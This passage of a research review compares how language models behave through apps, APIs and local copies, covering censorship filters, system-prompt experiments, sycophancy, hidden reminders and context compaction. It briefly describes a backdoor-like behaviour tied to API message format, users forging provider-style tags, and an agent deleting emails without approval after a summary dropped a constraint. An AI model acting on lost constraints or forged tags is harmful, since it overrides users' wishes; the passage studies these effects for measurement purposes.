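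Researchers can't correct API results by subtracting a standard amount, because the direction of the error varies. On the Stanford sycophancy test, six of the seven systems behaved better through the API and GPT 5.3 Instant behaved slightly worse. In the Princeton conversations, 4o behaved much worse through the API. The studies used different models and measures of bad behaviour, and the tests took place months apart, so researchers can't tell from them which of these differences explains the change in direction.

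Applying the same correction to every API score works badly even within the Stanford audit. Subtracting 3.4 points from each would bring 33 of the 63 scores closer to the app's, move 28 further away and leave 2 equally far off. For Haiku 4.5 on AITA, the corrected score would be 69.2 per cent, while the app scored 44.2 per cent. For GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag, the correction would increase the error from 3 points to more than 6.

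A single correction for each system wouldn't help much, since GPT 5.4 Thinking's gap was 0.6 points on HellaSwag and 19.0 on WinoGrande. A single correction for each benchmark would have the same problem, since gaps on AITA ranged from −3.0 to 28.4 points. The correction would have to be specific to both the system and the benchmark, and to calculate it the researcher would first have to run the benchmark in the app.

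## Comparisons of refusals in the app, the API and a local copy

Wang and colleagues scored almost nothing but wrong answers. Refusals need a different kind of test, and for models with public weights researchers can add a third route. They ask the same question in the app, through the API and on a local copy with none of the provider's software around it. The pattern of refusals then narrows down the cause:

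| Local copy | API | App | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | The weights are enough to produce the refusal |
| Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Something both hosted routes share, such as a filter |
| Answers | Answers | Refuses | Something in the app, such as its system prompt, router or filter |
| Refuses | Answers | Answers | Hosted instructions that loosen the model, or a faulty local set-up |

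When the app, the API and the local copy all refuse a question, the researcher knows that the weights can produce the refusal, but not whether they did so in the app, where a filter may have stopped the question before it reached the model.

This also means that she can't subtract one refusal rate from another to find how many questions a filter blocks. Suppose the local copy refuses 20 per cent of her questions, the app refuses 60 per cent, and a filter is the only difference. The filter must block at least 40 per cent of the questions, but it could block as many as 60 per cent, because it may also block questions the model would have refused anyway.

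### What has to match

The comparison assumes that the local copy and the hosted model are the same version, with the same chat template, numerical precision and settings, including any system prompt. Outsiders can rarely confirm all of this for the hosted model, and they can also make mistakes setting up the local copy.

In January 2025, Fortune (2025) ran a DeepSeek model on a MacBook Pro. The model answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and gave information about Xi Jinping that the online version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, had not given. R1 is far too large for a laptop, and Fortune explained that it had used a distilled version, a smaller model with eight billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The laptop and the website were therefore running different weights, which could explain the difference in answers even if the hosted service had no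 filter.

### Refusals in DeepSeek's weights

The difference in weights had a large effect on refusals. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions about politically sensitive topics in China. To exclude requests that most models refuse, such as for help with bombs or hacking, they removed any question that at least one of three models from OpenAI and Meta flagged as unsafe. They kept about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. They report that R1 censors such prompts even when people run it privately.

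Only 2.7 per cent of the censored replies were explicit refusals. The rest were stock statements favourable to China. In both cases, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes before answering. A study that searched for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

Because Naseh and colleagues chose the prompts by R1's reaction to them, this set can't show how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general. For that they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of them. They also gave the original prompts to DeepSeek's other models:

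| Model | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|
| R1 | 100%, because they selected the prompts this way |
| DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six distilled versions of R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |

So Fortune's laptop model probably answered because it had never learned most of R1's censorship, and its answers are weak evidence about filters on DeepSeek's website. The figure for V3 is harder to attribute to the model alone than the others are, because Naseh and colleagues used V3 through Microsoft's Azure, a hosted service with its own settings.

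They also showed that it takes little training to put this behaviour into a model. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples and trained a small Qwen model on it. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Other groups have tried to remove the behaviour. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes an approach that removes the parameters most associated with censorship in R1. Its developers report that the edited model answers political questions and keeps most of its benchmark performance. This is stronger evidence that the refusals come from the weights than a refusal on a local copy would be, because the developers changed only the weights and the refusals stopped.

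An answer that leaves something out is harder to trace. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more keywords from the prompt than the answer did. The paper treats this difference as suppression between reasoning and answer, by either a filter or training. That may be right, but reasoning usually restates the question, so some of the difference would probably appear on harmless topics too.

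### Filters in DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek's app adds its own filtering. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested the app and four other Chinese chat services in March 2025. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English and two forms of written Chinese, and asked each of the 240 versions five times. While their software typed the questions, they decrypted the traffic between the server and the browser to compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

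DeepSeek's app, running V3 with web search available, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. In about 62 per cent of the blocks, the server had already started sending an answer, often a nearly complete one, before an error message replaced it. The answer to "Who is the leader of China?" was replaced this way in at least four of five runs in every language, apparently because it names Xi Jinping. In these cases the researchers could separate the model from the filter without a local copy, because the traffic contained the model's answer.

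The app also blocked some questions before the model wrote anything, so the traffic for those questions contains no evidence of what the model would have said. DeepSeek displayed these blocks without warning, so users could not tell them from refusals by the model.

The questions the app blocked this way included one, asked in both forms of Chinese, about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Most of V3's explicit refusals in the *R1dacted* tests were also about Tiananmen. A researcher who got a refusal from both the app and a local copy of V3 might reasonably attribute both refusals to the weights, although in the app the question may never have reached the model.

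### DeepSeek's API and a local copy

Unlike these two studies, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* compared DeepSeek's own API with a local copy. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented this survey of 15 models in February 2026. They collected over 700,000 replies to sensitive statements in 13 languages, querying the hosted models from 12 countries. V3 was the only model they tested both through the API and locally.

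*Hard moderation* is a complete refusal to engage, including an empty reply or an error that cites policy. *Soft moderation* is a reply that holds something back or steers away from the question, for instance by answering a different one, burying the answer in disclaimers, referring the user to a helpline or giving false information. These terms aren't standard. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) uses "soft censorship" to mean silently leaving out a viewpoint, which would not cover a referral to a helpline.

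The paper contradicts itself on DeepSeek. According to its abstract, DeepSeek's soft moderation was 15.2 per cent higher, in relative terms, on the local copy than through the API. This would be surprising, since one expects a hosted service to add restrictions. But the results section gives these rates:

| | API | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft moderation | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard moderation | 3.5% | 4% |

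The paper's appendix also shows more soft moderation through the API, though the figure differs slightly (26.3 per cent). The abstract's claim, which the conclusion repeats, therefore most likely has the direction backwards, so the 15.2 per cent is not reliable evidence that local copies are stricter.

On the more likely reading of the results, the local copy showed most of the soft moderation that the API did, and slightly more outright refusals. The two differed more on some subjects. For statements about religion in China, the overall moderation rate was 41.4 per cent through the API and about 24 per cent locally.

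With this many replies, chance is unlikely to explain the 3.6-point average gap, but a difference in set-up could. Lipphardt and colleagues used default settings on both sides, and DeepSeek's defaults may not match those of the software they ran locally. Precision may have differed too. At one byte each, V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes. The researchers used eight H100 processors, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total in their standard version, so they may have had to compress the model to run it.

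The soft moderation rates also depend heavily on the classifier. Lipphardt and colleagues took a majority vote among two general models and a small classifier they had trained for the purpose. Their classifier labelled 54 per cent of all replies as soft moderation, compared with about 16 and 17 per cent for the general models. Part of the difference comes from what the term is taken to include. When Gemini replied to a hateful statement about gay people by disagreeing and explaining why, the trained classifier counted this as soft moderation and the general models did not. Lipphardt and colleagues side with their classifier, but many people would call that reply a straightforward answer.

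### Closed models

Researchers outside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can't run local copies of Claude, Gemini or GPT-5, so they can compare only the app and the API. In an early example from around spring 2024, Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter asked whether climate change is a hoax. Claude replied through the API that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while the chatbot at claude.ai firmly rejected the idea.

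In this case the API gave the evasive answer. The article attributes such differences to safeguards that companies add to their own chatbots, and Anthropic had told Proof News that its chatbot's election safeguards did not extend to the API. But the chatbot and the API may also have been running different versions. Anthropic updated the API while the reporter was working on the story, and the API's answer changed on another question, whether a journalist should take a bribe.

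The most systematic comparison so far is by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*. In October 2025 they sent 100 statements on subjects such as religion, politics and sexuality to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once on the website. Two of the researchers compared the replies in each pair and decided whether one was more moderated. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same separately:

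| Judge | Gemini: API more moderated | Gemini: web more | Ratio, web to API | ChatGPT: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more | Ratio, web to API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 2.0 | 13 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 7.0 | 5 | 78 | 15.6 |

All three judges found more moderation on the web, and Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter. However, estimates of the difference vary widely between judges. For the same 100 pairs of ChatGPT replies, the ratio is 1.4 with GPT-4o as the judge and 15.6 with Claude. The human ratio of 3.0 is based on four pairs.

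If the web and API versions were equally strict overall, each would be stricter in about half of the pairs where they differed. A sign test, which checks for a departure from that even split, shows no significant difference in the human or GPT-4o judgements for either system. Only Claude's judgements are clearly uneven, and Claude agreed with the researchers on 14 per cent of the ChatGPT pairs.

The group's trained classifier, which scored each reply separately, flagged 86 per cent of ChatGPT's web replies and 26 per cent of its API replies. For Gemini, it flagged fewer replies on the web (78 per cent) than through the API (89 per cent). So the claim that the web is stricter doesn't hold for Gemini under every method in the paper.

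Length alone does not seem to explain Claude's judgments. Claude found Gemini's web replies more moderated than its API replies, even though the web replies were shorter. ChatGPT's web replies were about twice as long as its API replies, which gave them more room for caveats. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they included no harmless statements. Such statements would have let them check whether the judges also saw "moderation" in ordinary differences of style.

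The two routes also differed in other ways. Each request began with the same sentence telling the model it was an expert at responding to statements, but the API requests used it as a system prompt, while the website requests included it in the user's message. ChatGPT's router may also have sent some of the web questions to a different model. The researchers say they can't determine the cause from outside.

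If a closed model refuses in both the app and the API, even a perfectly matched test can't show whether the refusal comes from the model's weights or from a filter that both routes share. APIs do have such filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested questions about Taiwan's status, reports that sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max produced an HTTP 400 error, a code for a rejected request, instead of a reply. Ablove and colleagues had seen the same code when Qwen's website blocked a question, so a filter in front of the model probably caused the error. A filter that returned a polite written refusal would be much harder to notice.

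If only the app refuses, the cause could be its system prompt, a filter, a router or a different version of the model. Intercepting the traffic can sometimes identify the cause without access to the weights, as it did for the answers that DeepSeek's server sent and then withdrew. But this works only with services that send text to the browser before they finish checking it. If a provider held back each reply until its filter approved it, the traffic would contain no trace of a blocked reply.

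## Experiments that change only the system prompt or message format

Comparing an app with an API changes several layers at once. A researcher can isolate one layer by staying on a single endpoint and sending the same user prompt under two conditions that differ only in the system prompt. Whatever the provider adds behind the endpoint is then the same in both conditions, so a reliable difference in the replies must come from the change in system prompt, even though she can't see those additions.

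In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people discussed a decision with a chatbot before making it. Two versions of the chatbot had identical system prompts, except that one added an instruction to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. Each participant used both versions in random order, and the experimenters chose the model, GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, at random. If people decided differently after talking to the version with the added instruction, that instruction was the cause.

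The two conditions should also run at the same time. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares personality scores under two prompts with the same meaning. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed little, while other models changed more. But the experimenters used the prompts in different periods and acknowledge that model updates may explain some of the differences. Alternating the prompts would have removed this problem.

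Researchers can still compare system prompts when the model also receives hidden instructions, like those Willison found with GPT-5. But the experiment then measures the effect of adding the researcher's prompt to OpenAI's, and the same prompt might have a different effect on its own.

### The same information in two places

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model responds differently when the system prompt, rather than the user, states the user's demographic group. The study covered 50 groups and six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all run at temperature zero. Once the user's group had been stated, the model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate classifier scored how negative each description was.

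For each described group, they subtracted the lowest negativity score from the highest across all the audiences. To use invented numbers, if a model's description of centrists scored 0.8 when it was talking to a socialist and 0.1 when it was talking to a centrist, the result would be 0.7. They averaged these ranges over the 50 groups and called the average "bias". The table shows how much larger it was when the system prompt named the user's group:

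| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

This measure shows how much a description changes with the audience, which isn't quite the same as prejudice. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists prop up an unjust status quo. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lack courage. When users identified themselves, the socialist and the nationalist got much the same neutral description. The measure also depends on the two most extreme scores for each group, so a single odd description can raise it.

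In a second task, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as allocating an organ for transplant. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which for four cases without ties is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user gave that information. Only one of the six pairs changed order, so Kendall's τ between the two rankings is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For five of the six models, naming the group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no demographic information than having the user name it did.

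However, the two conditions differed in more than placement. In one, the user's message began with "I am" and the group, and the system prompt was an ordinary one about being a helpful assistant. In the other, the system prompt named the group and included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction is close to a request for slanted answers. When Gemini explained its transplant ranking to the Black user in a caricature of Black American speech, it was arguably following the instruction. To measure placement alone, the experimenters would have had to include the instruction in both conditions or in neither.

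Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, kept the wording fixed. He gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, multiple-choice questions that it reliably answered correctly, and added a note naming a wrong answer. Sometimes a persuasive false argument followed. The same paragraph appeared at the end of the system message, at the top of the user's message or after the answer options. The table shows the change in the error rate, in percentage points:

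| Move | Note alone | Note with false argument |
|---|---|---|
| From after the options to before the question, within the user's message | −7.8 | +27.3 |
| From the top of the user's message to the end of the system message | −3.4 | −5.6 |

The second move, which changes the channel but keeps the paragraph just before the question, had a fairly small effect. Moving the paragraph after the question had a much larger effect, and the direction of that effect depended on whether the paragraph included an argument. An experiment that compares a system prompt with a note at the end of the user's message therefore mostly measures the effect of text order.

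The user's identity came before the task in both of Neumann's conditions, so order can't explain that result. If the channel matters as little there as it did for Qwen, the extra instruction probably caused much of the gap. But Ni tested one model on a different task, and the channel may matter more elsewhere. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment that put the same block of rules before an essay task, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Moving the rules to the user's message improved compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and reduced it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. Among the other three models, compliance improved for one, fell slightly for another and showed no clear change for the third.

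### The same model through two APIs

Software can also change the format in which messages reach a model. OpenAI offers most of its models through two APIs, the older Chat Completions API and the newer Responses API. In *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, safety researchers describe fine-tuning an OpenAI model (training it further on their own examples) to write ungrammatically. At temperature zero, the model made grammatical errors in almost 90 per cent of its answers through Chat Completions and in 10 per cent through Responses. The training had seemed to fail because the web page where the researchers tried out the model had switched to the Responses API.

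The researchers saw smaller differences in other models. One that they had trained to take risks answered some prompts differently through the two APIs. Each API repeated its own answer every time, so random sampling did not cause the difference.

The Responses API labels text as "input_text" or "output_text", while Chat Completions uses "text" for both. The researchers hypothesize that OpenAI may convert these labels into different special tokens before the model reads them. A model that had seen only the Chat Completions tokens during fine-tuning could then have learned to write badly only when those tokens were present. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a trained behaviour that depends on a seemingly irrelevant detail of the prompt.

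They couldn't check this, because OpenAI doesn't show callers the tokens. OpenAI's migration guide uses the label "output_text" in an example reply, but this doesn't reveal what the model received. They also suspected, but hadn't verified, that the problem affected only fine-tuned models. A reader then reported that ordinary gpt-4o-mini answered one prompt with only a "rejected" tag through Responses, but with detailed reasoning through Chat Completions.

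The closest thing to an answer from OpenAI is a second-hand report in *Inconsistent Fine-Tune Behavior*, a thread on its developer forum. A user with a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on images described a similar failure and wrote that OpenAI had confirmed a "platform limitation" that made Responses run the base model even when the request named a fine-tuned one. Another user, whose fine-tuned model worked through Responses, suspected that the support answer came from a hallucinating chatbot. Further tests by users suggested that the fine-tuning was lost only when a request included an image.

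If something similar happened to the ungrammatical model, the Responses API was running different weights, and the token hypothesis is wrong. The 10 per cent of answers that still contained errors count slightly against this, since an ordinary OpenAI model would rarely write ungrammatically. A third possibility is that one API adds a hidden system message. One forum user recovered what looked like such a message, containing rules about images, placed before his own instructions. The researchers showed that switching APIs changed the model's behaviour, but the switch may have changed several things behind the endpoint. They advise using Chat Completions for fine-tuned models and running evaluations through both APIs.

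### Self-description with and without a chat template

With an open model, a researcher can change the format herself. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 about its inner life, with and without its chat template:

| Reply | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to itself as an AI | 33.8% | 5.2% |
| Claims an inner life when asked directly | 8.0% | 32.4% |
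| Denies an inner life after the prompt has said it has none | 92.0% | 48.8% |

Removing the template quadrupled the claims to have an inner life, even though the template contains no information about consciousness. This shows that a trained behaviour can depend heavily on the markers around a message, which makes the token hypothesis about OpenAI's models more plausible.

Before post-training, the same network claimed an inner life in 30.0 per cent of replies to the direct questions, almost the same rate as the trained model without its template. The untrained version was probably continuing the text as a person might have written it, so the result without the template doesn't show that the template was hiding the model's real opinion. Larger commercial models undergo far more post-training, and Šekrst leaves open whether their self-descriptions depend as much on format.

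Prompt wording can have a large effect on bigger models. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models from three families almost always claimed subjective experience after prompts that induced self-reference, but tended to give stock disclaimers when prompts raised consciousness directly. That experiment did not isolate the system prompt. A more direct test for Claude would be to compare its answers with and without the line in Anthropic's old system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had the model treat its own consciousness as an open question.

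### Sycophancy, warmth and personality

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a system prompt can reduce sycophancy in eight current models. A simulated user pressed each model to endorse an unjustified view or praise weak work over five exchanges, and a judge model checked for unwarranted agreement. In separate conversations, the judge checked whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings and respected their choices, so a model could fail by being either too agreeable or too cold.

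An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model:

| Model | Sycophantic, baseline prompt | Sycophantic, accuracy prompt | Cold, baseline prompt | Cold, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

The largest and smallest reductions in sycophancy rates were 57.0 and 24.3 points. Repeating the runs moved the rates by only 3 to 5 points. The prompt also changed the models' ranking. Gemini was the most sycophantic of the eight models under the baseline prompt, but Kimi K3 was the most sycophantic under the accuracy prompt, at 22.3 per cent.

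A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, reduced sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested and produced almost no cold replies. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well outside their test.

Assigning a model a personality can also change how sycophantic it is. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open models. The persona changed sycophancy much more in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. In some models, agreeableness had no effect on sycophancy or reduced it.

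Effect sizes in this field are hard to compare. The persona study uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), which covers GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, divides the change in a questionnaire score by the length of its scale:

effect = (average with the prompt − baseline average) / 4

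On a scale from 1 to 5, a one-point shift divided by the scale's range is an effect of 0.25. If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the same shift would give a Cohen's d of 5. Cohen's d can therefore be very large simply because a model answers consistently. Dividing by the range avoids this problem, but the result doesn't show whether the shift is larger than the usual variation between runs.

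### How far the results carry over

Researchers wrote their own prompts for most of these experiments. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), which studies odd behaviours that models pick up by accident from their training data, includes a test with the real system prompts that Anthropic publishes. Adding them made such behaviours in Claude much rarer but did not eliminate them. Someone who looked for these behaviours through the API without a system prompt would therefore probably overestimate how often the app's users see them.

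The instructions in the prompts may have opposed the quirks, or any long text before the question might have had an effect. In Ni's experiment, adding everyday sentences about things like soup and tomatoes to the misleading note reduced errors by 4 to 7 points. A control prompt of the same length on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations.

When a company doesn't publish its full prompt, researchers have to reconstruct it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on chatbots' memories, used a leaked Claude prompt of 252,127 characters. Running it in full was expensive, so the study kept the parts about memory and cut most of the other tool instructions. This was sensible for the study's question, but no Claude user had received the shortened prompt. Even fuller copies failed to reproduce the apps' scores in the Stanford audit.

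A faithful copy of a system prompt can also go out of date quickly. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked and published prompts, documents how prompts grow and how often companies revise them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) shows several changes to the prompt of xAI's "Ask Grok" function within one week in July 2025.

An effect can also be specific to one model. Ni cites a comparison in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and under 1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A researcher who tested only Qwen might have reported a serious weakness of language models in general.

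## Studies of long conversations: reminders, truncation and compaction

In a long conversation, a provider's software can continue to change what the model reads after supplying the system prompt. It can add reminders that the user never sees. When the conversation outgrows the context window, it can drop the oldest turns (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). The transcript on the user's screen still shows every turn, so a researcher who works from it may conclude that the model ignored text that the software had removed.

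Suppose a woman with a bad back talks to a chatbot for 40 turns, each turn being one message and its reply. In turn 3 she mentions a stomach ulcer and asks the chatbot never to suggest ibuprofen. In turn 40 she asks what she can take tonight. Here is what she sees, and what the model might receive under each kind of change:

| Part | User's screen | Model, with a reminder | Model, after truncation | Model, after compaction |
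|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing | In full | In full | In full |
| Turns 1–10, with the ulcer | In full | In full | Nothing | "User has back pain and wants gentle exercises" |
| Turns 11–30 | In full | In full | In full | Covered by the same summary |
| Turns 31–39 | In full | In full | In full | In full |
| Turn 40 | Her question | Her question and a hidden instruction | Her question | Her question |

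In the last two columns, her request is no longer in the model's input, so the model hasn't disregarded it if it suggests ibuprofen. A product can also combine all three changes.

Most chats of 40 turns are too short to trigger truncation or compaction. At 600 tokens a turn, 40 turns take up 24,000 tokens, while Anthropic's paid plans have context windows of 200,000 to a million tokens. Conversations usually get near these limits only when they contain long documents, search results or the output of other tools.

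### Reminders

In its app prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model that it may receive reminders "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". Anthropic lists six: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. The prompt doesn't include their wording.

Anthropic appends the long-conversation reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions as a conversation goes on. The prompt doesn't give the number of turns that triggers it. Anthropic promises that no reminder will reduce Claude's restrictions, so if reminders affect Claude's willingness to comply, they should make it more cautious.

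The system prompt is no evidence either way on whether the reminder changes Claude's tone. A user who finds Claude colder at turn 30 can't see whether a reminder came with that turn. Asking Claude doesn't settle it, because the system prompt describes the reminder in every conversation, so Claude could give a convincing account of one it never received.

A researcher could test this through the API, where Anthropic lets developers insert system messages partway through a conversation, including some that the model receives for only one turn. She could send the same 30 turns many times, add the extra message in half of the runs, and compare the replies. She would have to guess at the wording, though, and the app puts its reminder in the user's message rather than in a system message. Pasting a homemade reminder into the app would be a poor substitute, because Anthropic tells Claude in its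 prompt to treat tagged text in the user's message with caution. Users can write tags that look as if they come from Anthropic.

More detail is available for Claude Code, but it comes from outsiders. Piebald's *claude code system prompts*, a collection by a company that makes a tool for programmers, listed about 40 system reminders in January 2026. By April it tracked changes to Claude Code's prompts across 157 versions. If that record is right, two studies of "Claude" in Claude Code a few months apart could easily have involved different reminders.

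### What the developers document

Compaction is optional in both the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. OpenAI lets developers set a token threshold above which its server condenses the conversation, or request compaction when they choose. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes the same two options and a third, in which developers write their own summariser.

| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API | Claude's apps |
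|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer's threshold or request | The developer's threshold or request | Conversation close to the context limit |
| What remains | An encrypted item, sometimes with earlier messages | A summary, with recent turns if the developer keeps them | A summary of earlier messages; the full history stays in storage |
| Can a researcher avoid it? | Yes, by not requesting it | Yes, by not requesting it | Apparently, by switching off code execution |
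| Can she read the result? | Not the encrypted item | Yes, in the reply | She may see only a note that Claude is "organizing its thoughts" |

The difference in the last row matters a good deal for research, because a researcher can search the summary from Anthropic's threshold compaction for the ulcer, but can only infer what OpenAI's compaction item contains from the model's later answers. OpenAI describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user's request for a landing page for a "dog petting cafe" stays readable and everything else is in the encrypted item.

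According to Anthropic, Claude's apps summarise chats automatically only when code execution is enabled. Turning off code execution to stop the summaries also removes a tool, so comparing long chats with and without summaries would change two things at once. OpenAI has written that ChatGPT also uses compaction.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* gave a default threshold of 150,000 tokens and the text of the default summary instructions. Under those instructions, Claude should record whatever would help it continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." They contain nothing about standing requests from the user, such as a request never to suggest ibuprofen. Developers can replace the instructions with their own.

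Compaction can change settings as well as text. If a developer using OpenAI's API raises the reasoning effort partway through a conversation, automatic compaction keeps the new value, but after manual compaction she has to send it again. A researcher who forgets this might blame the summary for worse answers when the actual cause was lower reasoning effort.

Software can also remove material from the context according to set rules. Anthropic's *Context editing* includes an example that clears old tool results once the input passes 30,000 tokens and keeps only the latest three. User messages remain, but if someone asks in turn 40 about a web page that Claude read in turn 5, the page may no longer be in the context.

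Evaluation software can also affect how a conversation is compacted. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, can use a provider's own compaction where there is one. It also has an automatic setting that falls back to an ordinary summary for other models. Two models tested with that setting could therefore have their histories condensed by different methods.

### What summaries leave out

*Lost in Context Compaction* tested whether summaries keep "side constraints", its term for instructions about how to carry out a task that still apply in later turns. In one example, the summary dropped such a constraint and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent (a model that acts through tools) to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

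*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested each compaction method on 750 cases covering chat, tool use and long research tasks. A further set used constraints that real users had given to coding agents. On that set, at most 28.6 per cent of the constraints survived.

Someone who read only the transcript of the email case would probably report that the agent had defied its user. The instruction it seemed to defy was not in the model's input when it deleted the emails. However, in Anthropic's system Claude writes the summary, so leaving out an important instruction is also something the model did. Researchers studying obedience should count this separately, as a failure of summarising.

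*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that such losses last because later requests contain only the compacted version, so whatever a summary omits can't reach the model again. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nothing in the compacted text reveals an error, so the model can't discover one by rereading. Long sessions are compacted repeatedly. If an instruction has an independent 80 per cent chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving three is about 51 per cent (0.8³).

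Compaction may also discard a larger share of longer conversations. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that, in four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, the length of a summary hardly depended on the length of the input or on the prompt. If every summary were 2,000 tokens long, for example, a 50,000-token conversation would be compressed 25-fold and a 150,000-token one 75-fold. If a model then seemed to remember less of the longer conversation, the compression could be the cause.

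*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), however, compared ways of compacting on long agent tasks and found that none consistently beat the default, in which the model summarises its own work. Even saving the full earlier context to a file the agent could consult gave no consistent advantage. This suggests that the default summaries lost little that those tasks required, since the file should otherwise have helped.

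The two findings are compatible. A benchmark usually states its task at the start, and an agent can often recover a lost detail by reopening the relevant file. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* acknowledges that in real sessions, much of the context is user instructions that exist nowhere else. If compaction drops the ulcer mentioned in turn 3, the agent has no file from which to recover it. A good benchmark score after compaction is therefore weak evidence that a product remembers what its users asked for.

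### One model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

In September 2026, context management produced one of the largest known differences between two scores for the same model, on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to learn them by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so wasting actions on relearning a rule lowers the score.

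ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation behind the test, reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
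| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are the best scores with each harness, and they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at max effort to 80.5 points at low effort.

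OpenAI had described the likely mechanism in July, after testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness of that time worked roughly like this:

1. The model received the state of the game, reasoned about it privately and chose an action.
2. The harness discarded the reasoning but kept the action and any brief notes.
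3. On the next turn, the model had to work out the game again from that record.
4. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

Suppose the model reasons at move 12 that blue tiles open doors. If it doesn't write this in its notes, it has to infer the rule again at move 13. Once truncation has removed the moves that revealed the rule, it may have to experiment again. When reasoning was retained and compaction replaced truncation, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

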